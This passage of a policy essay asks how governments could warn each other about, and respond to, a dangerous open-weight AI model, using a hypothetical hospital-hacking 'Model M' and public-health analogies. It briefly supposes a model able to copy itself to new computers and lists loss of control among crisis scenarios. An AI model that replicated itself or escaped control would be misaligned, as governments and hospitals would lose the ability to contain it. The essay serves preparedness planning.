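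The main duty should therefore fall on governments that know of a listed capability, wherever the model comes from. The agreement would have to define knowing and, like New York's law for developers, should not require certainty. The deadline could run from when any public agency has credible evidence of the capability. Country C could not then avoid the deadline by leaving the university's email unanswered.

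Every government that knows of a finding should have to report it unless the international body has confirmed that it already has it. If the duty fell only on the first government to learn, each could assume that another had already reported, and outsiders could not easily establish who was first. Duplicate reports do little harm. If three governments knew and each had an independent 60% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one would report is about 94%. The 60% is an assumption, and the chance of a report would be lower if the three were close allies with the same reasons to stay silent.

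States A and B would still have useful duties after the first report, because only A can demand the developer's records and only B can demand the platform's download figures.

A government that tests many models would have to report more often than one that tests none. That would discourage testing, but only slightly, because writing a confidential report takes far less work than finding the danger.

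### Why a government might say nothing

Country A might worry about its developer's sales. After Omicron, A could reasonably expect other governments to respond to a warning by banning the company's products, even though a ban would do nothing about the copies already downloaded. Relations between the United States and China make this fear realistic. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes American companies' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official who reads this may doubt that a candid report about a Chinese model would stay a technical matter.

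An agreement could borrow from Article 43 by requiring a government that restricts a reported developer to explain within 48 hours how the restriction protects people. South Africa's experience suggests that explanations alone would not be enough, so the agreement should also forbid governments from using a confidential report as evidence for trade measures. This ban would be hard to enforce, because a government could claim it learned about the model elsewhere. Another possible incentive is to help countries that report.

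Commercial rivalry can also produce too many reports. If country C has its own AI companies, a warning about A's model could help them win customers. This is another reason to have laboratories in several countries repeat the test.

Intelligence agencies have a different reason to stay silent, since they may want to use the capability themselves. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft only after somebody stole its attack tool. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May the tool helped the WannaCry attack spread around the world and disrupt about a third of the hospital trusts in England, where many computers lacked the fix.

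The agency had at least a plausible argument for secrecy while it alone knew about the flaw. The argument is weaker for a model with public weights, because anyone can run the same experiments. In the earlier example, somebody else had a 10% chance of rediscovering the ability each week, so an agency that kept quiet for six months would have only about a 6% chance of still being the only one to know.

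Governments would probably refuse an agreement that made them reveal how their intelligence agencies work. The nuclear convention handled this by making reports of weapons accidents voluntary, and all five recognised nuclear powers said they intended to report such accidents. An AI agreement could cover military and intelligence agencies but limit what they must disclose. A government would have to report the model and what it can do, but not who discovered this or how. Some agencies would still say nothing, and other countries could rarely prove it.

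### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing announced their incident channel after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same. Both establish a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text refers to AI.

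The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents left out nearly everything that the IHR specify. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no start date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked in November whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end.

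On 10 November, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent repeated that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That promise is separate from the channel, which press accounts of the meeting do not report had opened. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet published its own summary. The same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

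Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the United States and China each first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments then need a common threshold (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for*). He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

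Karson and Koh, who work on AI policy at the research group IAPS, wrote *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* before the September agreement. They argue that governments should start building a channel now and improve domestic reporting in parallel, because AI is advancing quickly and a channel takes time to build. This seems right for the channel itself, since agreeing on telephone numbers and a standard form takes little effort. Triolo's objection applies to what governments can report through it, because a government cannot pass on an incident that its own companies have hidden from it.

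Karson and Koh propose a deliberately modest channel. The United States and China would use it voluntarily to share technical facts about incidents, while accusations and intelligence would be handled elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run it, perhaps the State Department with CAISI on the American side, and the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, on the Chinese side.

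They also want officials to use the channel for routine exchanges, and past crises support the idea. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have a separate telephone link, but they need 48 hours' notice to set up a call. Officials who exchange test messages every week would at least know whom to ring and would notice quickly if the other side stopped answering. But routine use cannot make a government answer in a political crisis, and a government has no duty to answer if the channel is voluntary.

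The invented Model M would fall outside their proposal, which defines an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The university's simulation endangered nobody. In May, Bessent had mentioned talks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. That would address a danger closer to Model M's, but it could do little about weights that anybody can already download.

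### Is there any binding duty to warn others about AI?

More countries take part in the network of government AI institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members compare testing methods and run joint tests, so they would be good candidates to repeat the university's work. But the network is voluntary, China is not a founding member, and the members have not promised to warn one another about dangerous models.

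The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and lists cross-border exchange of risk information and joint exercises among the clearest gaps. Its data end on 31 August 2026, before the US-China agreement, but including that agreement would hardly change the result, because the channel links only two governments and has not yet opened.

Some existing law comes close to a duty to warn. Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities must tell the European Commission about serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but an incident counts as serious only if it leads to actual harm or disruption. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, parties are to exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but only "as appropriate", with no deadline or list of events they must report.

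General international law may also require states to warn one another. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. A lawyer could argue that a government must likewise warn other countries if it knows that an AI model from its territory poses a grave danger. Nobody can say whether a court would accept that argument for a model that is already on computers in a hundred countries, and a judgment would come years too late to help the hospitals.

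For now, no binding rule clearly requires A, B or C to tell anyone about the hypothetical Model M. Even if A were China and C the United States, US officials would have to decide whether a simulated attack belonged in a channel meant for incidents. Hospitals in other countries would hear about it only if one of the two governments chose to tell them.

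## What can governments do once warned, if the weights cannot be recalled?

After a warning about a published AI model, governments can repair the systems it might attack, prepare hospitals to work without computers, and make the model somewhat harder to obtain. They cannot isolate every copy the way health workers isolate patients to end an outbreak. Public health is still a useful guide, because health officials often have to act on an alarm before anyone has a cure.

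### Different advice for different countries

When the WHO's Director-General declares an international emergency, they also issue temporary recommendations on how governments should respond. These are non-binding and expire after three months unless extended. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) sorts countries by how close they were to the virus.

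| Countries | Risk in May 2026 | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Congo and Uganda, which had confirmed cases | Very high in Congo, high in Uganda | Investigate every alert within 24 hours; isolate patients and check their contacts daily for 21 days; screen departing travellers; stop patients and contacts from travelling abroad |
| Countries that share a land border with either | High | Prepare laboratories and response teams; hold exercises; store protective equipment near the border; treat even one suspected case as an emergency |
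| All others | Low | Tell doctors and travellers what to look for; choose laboratories and isolation facilities; prepare to bring home exposed citizens |

A country that finds its first case immediately follows the advice for affected countries, so its officials do not have to wait for new instructions. The WHO did not recommend that any country suspend flights from Congo and Uganda or refuse entry to travellers from those countries.

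WHO changed its advice as the outbreak changed. Its *Second Meeting of the Ihr Emergency Committee On the Epidemic of Ebola* (2026) labels each recommendation from August as new, modified or extended, so officials could quickly see what was different. The new ones included faster customs clearance for supplies and easier entry for foreign responders, presumably because supplies and responders had been arriving too slowly.

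The recommendations could not rely on a vaccine. Only one Ebola vaccine is licensed, and WHO (2026) found too little evidence to tell whether it protects people against Bundibugyo virus. Health workers had to find and isolate patients, trace their contacts, prevent infections in hospitals and make burials safe. WHO expected that even an effective vaccine would supplement these measures rather than replace them.

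Uganda controlled its outbreak without an approved vaccine. It had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). Congo, by contrast, had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by 24 November (Tribune Online, *WHO demands faster vaccine trials as DR Congo death toll hits 5,900*, 2026).

This contrast doesn't prove that Uganda followed the advice better, because Uganda started with two patients who had caught the virus in Congo, whereas Congo already had a large outbreak in a conflict zone. Within six months of the declaration, the WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care in Congo. In September, experts advising the Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, found that about 60% of reported deaths were still occurring in the community (allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress,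 but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*), so many patients had evidently never reached a treatment centre.

An AI agreement could also give countries different advice, based on their exposure rather than their location. For the invented Model M, countries where somebody had used it to attack a hospital would get the most urgent advice. Countries whose hospitals have the weaknesses it exploited in the simulation would come next. Other countries could check whether their hospitals have those weaknesses.

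### What every country must be able to do

Recommendations help only if a country can carry them out. Annex 1 of the IHR therefore lists core capacities, the minimum abilities that every country must develop and maintain. Local health services must be able to detect and report events and immediately start control measures. The national government must be able to send specialists, laboratory help and supplies, and to reach senior officials at any hour to approve further measures. It also needs an emergency plan, and its main ports and airports must be able to assess and isolate sick travellers.

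Many countries missed the original June 2012 deadline for building these capacities. By late 2014, 64 countries had told the WHO that they met the requirements, 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not reported their status. The countries assessed themselves, so fewer than 64 may have been able to respond well.

The equivalent for AI could start modestly, by requiring each country to have an office that can be reached at any hour, up-to-date contacts for its hospitals, a team that can help a hospital restore its systems, and an official with authority to contact hosting platforms. Countries without a testing laboratory could arrange to use another country's, much as some send virus samples abroad.

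### How published weights differ from a virus

| | Virus | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | It copies itself inside living hosts and sometimes mutates | Anyone can copy the file exactly, at almost no cost |
| Spread | It passes between people, usually without anyone intending it | The file goes wherever somebody downloads it, within hours |
| Human intent | It makes people ill whatever they intend | Harm usually requires somebody to misuse the model |
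| Detection | Patients have symptoms, and laboratories can test them | Private use leaves no central record, but anyone can test the file |
| Natural decline | An outbreak can fade as people become immune | The file does not decay, though its attacks stop working once defenders fix the flaws |
| Containment | Isolating patients can end an outbreak | Deleting one copy leaves the others |

A warning about AI capabilities is less effective if criminals read it too, and poor detection makes it hard for officials to tell whether it worked. A health ministry can see cases fall, but a cybersecurity agency that sees no attacks may not know whether hospitals have become safer or nobody has tried to attack them yet.

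The differences in copying, decline and containment mainly change the purpose of a warning. Suppose each person with a virus infects two others on average. If isolation prevents 60% of these infections, the average drops to 0.8. One hundred new cases then lead to 80 in the next round, 64 in the round after that, and about 11 in the tenth.

Suppose people downloaded the invented Model M 1,000 times a week for ten weeks, making 10,000 copies. If removing it from the main host then prevents 90% of new downloads, there will be 11,000 copies after another ten weeks instead of 20,000. Because removal slows the growth in copies but doesn't reduce their number, a warning about weights should aim to reduce the number of vulnerable hospitals, much as vaccination reduces the number of people who can catch a disease.

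Border controls are useless against model weights because of the way files spread. But unlike an infection, which can pass to other people before anyone notices, an attack on one hospital does not by itself give the model to another attacker. If a model could copy itself to new computers, this advantage would be lost, and governments would also have to find and shut down the copies.

### What could officials do about Model M?

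Suppose a second laboratory has confirmed the university's finding about the invented Model M, and nobody has yet attacked a real hospital.

Country B could ask the hosting platform to remove the model. This would stop many casual users from getting it, especially if the platform also removed modified versions. Staff could find exact copies by their hashes, but they would have to search for modified ones by name and description.

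Meta had a similar problem with LLaMA, a model whose weights it gave to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, someone shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from one another. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but it could not remove the ones on people's computers.

Removal can achieve more at companies that run open models for paying customers. The largest models need expensive chips, so many people use these companies instead of running the models themselves. The companies can block hacking requests or withdraw a model, just as the developer of a closed model can. Either step would hinder an attacker with little money, but not one with suitable computers. It would also inconvenience legitimate users, including defenders who want to test their own systems with Model M.

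If the model relies on a particular software flaw, urgent patching would probably help most, because no attacker can exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use. But some medical devices no longer receive updates, and a hospital cannot always switch off a scanner to install one. It may have to disconnect old devices from the rest of its network instead.

Governments also need a way to mark a repair as urgent before anyone has exploited the flaw. The United States publishes a list of flaws that attackers have already used, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by a set date. A flaw that Model M had exploited only in a simulation would not qualify for the list, and most hospitals are not required to follow it.

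Even incomplete patching is worthwhile. In the earlier example, an attacker who tried 50 hospitals with a 5% chance of success at each would break into 2.5 of them on average. If half the hospitals blocked the attack completely, the average would fall to 1.25. The chance of at least one break-in would fall less, from 92% to 72%, so the other measures would still matter.

Hospitals can prepare for a successful cyberattack by keeping offline backups and practising with paper records. When criminals attacked Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals had to return to paper, and a full recovery took about four months. Good backups could shorten such a recovery, and they help even when nobody predicted the attack, but they cannot prevent thieves from publishing stolen patient records.

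Better threat monitoring could catch an attack before it does much damage. The laboratory could run Model M against its simulated network, record the traces the model leaves and send hospitals a list of signs to look for. However, a differently trained version might leave other traces, and a small hospital may have nobody watching its network at night.

The police can go after attackers whichever model they use. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers and websites belonging to LockBit, a group that extorted money by locking victims' files. The operation damaged the group, but it was back online within a week. Investigations are also slow, some governments refuse to extradite suspects, and downloading a legal model gives the police little reason to act.

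Finally, the developer could make its next release safer. Before publishing the new model, it could fine-tune it as the university did, remove hacking material from the training data as Moonshot did, or give defenders early access. These steps might keep attackers from getting something even more capable, but they would not make Model M less dangerous. Attackers could keep using it or choose another company's model.

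Officials should probably begin with patches and backups, because these protect hospitals even if the warning about Model M turns out to be exaggerated. Removing the model is harder to justify on weak evidence, since it burdens legitimate users and adds little protection once the file is widely available.

If the university had instead found that Model M could help somebody make a dangerous virus, governments could ask companies that make DNA to order to screen their orders, which means comparing the requested sequences with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. Like patching, screening can stop an attacker whichever model provided the instructions. But not every company screens, and some laboratories can make short pieces of DNA themselves. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past screening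 software, and that an update caught most but not all of them.

### Is the ability to respond the bottleneck?

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that governments' limited ability to respond is the bottleneck in AI crises. California, New York and the EU require companies to report incidents, but a report is of little use unless the government receiving it can work out what happened, contain the danger and repair the damage.

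Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan around the abilities they would need in many kinds of crisis instead of predicting which is most likely. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The resulting plans did not allow for a disease like covid-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

Their method has four steps:

1. Planners collect scenarios about hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each type, they choose three features with two options each and look for scenarios covering all eight combinations. For hacking, the features are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access, and whether the AI acts without human approval.
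2. They list abilities that a government might need. Each combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed AI system.
3. They judge whether each ability is relevant to each scenario, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on three-point scales.
4. The government chooses a decision rule. It might favour abilities that help in many scenarios without severe side effects, or only those that would change the outcome of a crisis.

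In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. A government could therefore start working on coordination before its ministers agree on which risks matter most.

The ranking changed when the team counted only abilities that would decide the outcome. Containing a deployed system was decisive in 32% of scenarios, the highest share, and mobilising institutions in just 4%. This is discouraging for open-weight models, because publishing the weights makes containment much harder.

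The pilot also measured how often a government would need an ability it could not improvise in time. The rate was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for hacking, where existing institutions can do more. So governments may be better prepared for the invented Model M than for some other AI dangers.

These numbers are weak evidence. Each ability received at most two ratings, all from the research team, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the results as tentative. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so they do not measure what any real country lacks.

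Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government with only some of the necessary abilities "may effectively hold nothing". They base this on loss-of-control scenarios, some of which required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. Their reasoning fits Model M poorly, because a country that protects only half its hospitals has still achieved a lot.

A checklist can also give false comfort, because the ability to respond is useful only if leaders decide to use it. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries' preparedness for outbreaks, put the United States first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had far more covid-19 deaths per person than New Zealand, which ranked 35th.

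Still, the broader argument is plausible. A patch was available before WannaCry hit English hospitals, so another warning would have helped only if it had led more hospitals to install it.

Two of the team's recommendations are cheap enough to adopt without better data. Governments should decide in advance which institution will lead in each type of crisis, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, software suppliers and allied regulators. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already recommended regular drills for the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In a drill for Model M, officials could test whether they can reach every hospital within a day and how many hospitals can restore a critical system from a backup.

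### Can a warning do more harm than good?

A warning without a remedy might frighten patients and alert criminals to which model to download, while leaving hospitals as vulnerable as before. Whether it does more harm than good depends on how many attacks it encourages and how many hospitals it helps.

The expected number of break-ins is the number of attempts multiplied by the share of hospitals that are vulnerable and the chance that an attack on a vulnerable hospital succeeds. Suppose all hospitals are vulnerable at first, and a public warning about a hypothetical Model M increases attempts by 50%. Expected break-ins then fall only if more than a third of hospitals protect themselves. They fall by 40% if 60% of hospitals do so, but rise by 35% if only 10% do.

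The 50% figure is an assumption, but the calculation shows why the same public warning could help one country and harm another. A country with well-staffed hospitals may easily protect more than a third of them, but one with few technicians may not.

After a warning, defenders can usually do something useful even without a complete remedy. Uganda stopped Ebola transmission without an approved vaccine, and hospitals can likewise close unused remote-access accounts and test their backups before anyone knows how to block Model M completely. Secrecy would not last anyway, since somebody else may find the same ability. Some of the attacks prompted by a warning would therefore have happened later without one, when hospitals might have been less prepared.

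The objection to a public alert is strongest when hospitals can do almost nothing and few people know about the danger. In that case, officials should tell only those who can develop a remedy, and set a date for reconsidering a public alert.

Governments can reduce needless alarm by telling people what not to do. In May 2026 the WHO told countries not to close their borders over Ebola, because such measures are "usually implemented out of fear" and have no scientific basis, according to a copy of its advice posted by Pakenham-Walsh, who coordinates a health-information network. WHO's *Implementation of border health and international travel-related temporary recommendations* (2026), published days later, gives guidance for countries without a land border with the affected areas. In an alert about Model M, governments could similarly tell hospitals not to shut down working systems unless they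 find signs of an attack.

### Should warned countries also receive help?

Governments have long argued about what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO, complaining that foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Countries agreed on rules for pandemic influenza in 2011, but not for other diseases.

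The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 is supposed to fill that gap through its Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return they would get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production as they made it, and donate at least half of that.

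Governments left the details to an annex that they have yet to finish, and countries cannot sign the agreement without it. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. If nobody knows who used a sequence, poorer countries cannot easily hold a company to a promise to share its vaccine. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by a group that campaigns for developing countries, reports that in September governments also disagreed about which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should include.

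The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that negotiators planned three more rounds, in January, February and March. They hope to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

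The same bargain would not work for open weights. Indonesia had influence because it could withhold its samples, but any laboratory can download the hypothetical Model M. A poor country with vulnerable hospitals has nothing comparable to offer in exchange for help, unless its own researchers have found a danger that others don't yet know about.

Countries still have good reasons to help each other. Criminals who extort money from one country's hospitals can use the money to attack another's, and a government that expects help has more reason to report what it finds. Software fixes are also easier to share than vaccines, because every hospital can install the same update, while a dose given to one country is unavailable to another. Countries should therefore get fixes and lists of warning signs whether or not they have reported anything.

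Some defensive tools, such as a program that finds weak hospital networks, are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Governments might give such a program only to trusted national agencies or let those agencies request scans. Defenders may also want access to closed models with strong hacking skills. When a company limits such a model to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, an agreement could call for some of them to come from countries without leading AI developers.

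Skilled people will often be the scarcest resource. A hospital with one part-time technician may need somebody to install the update and check the backups. Health agencies face similar costs. In June 2026, the Africa CDC and the WHO launched a plan to raise $518 million to help African countries prepare for and respond to Ebola (WHO's *Ebola outbreak in Africa* (2026)). An AI fund could pay for regional teams ready to travel or work remotely when a warning arrives.

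Those teams should start work during the confidential stage, because a public alert is most likely to harm the countries that have protected the fewest hospitals. Governments could extend that stage briefly if many hospitals still needed help, but only until a date fixed in advance.
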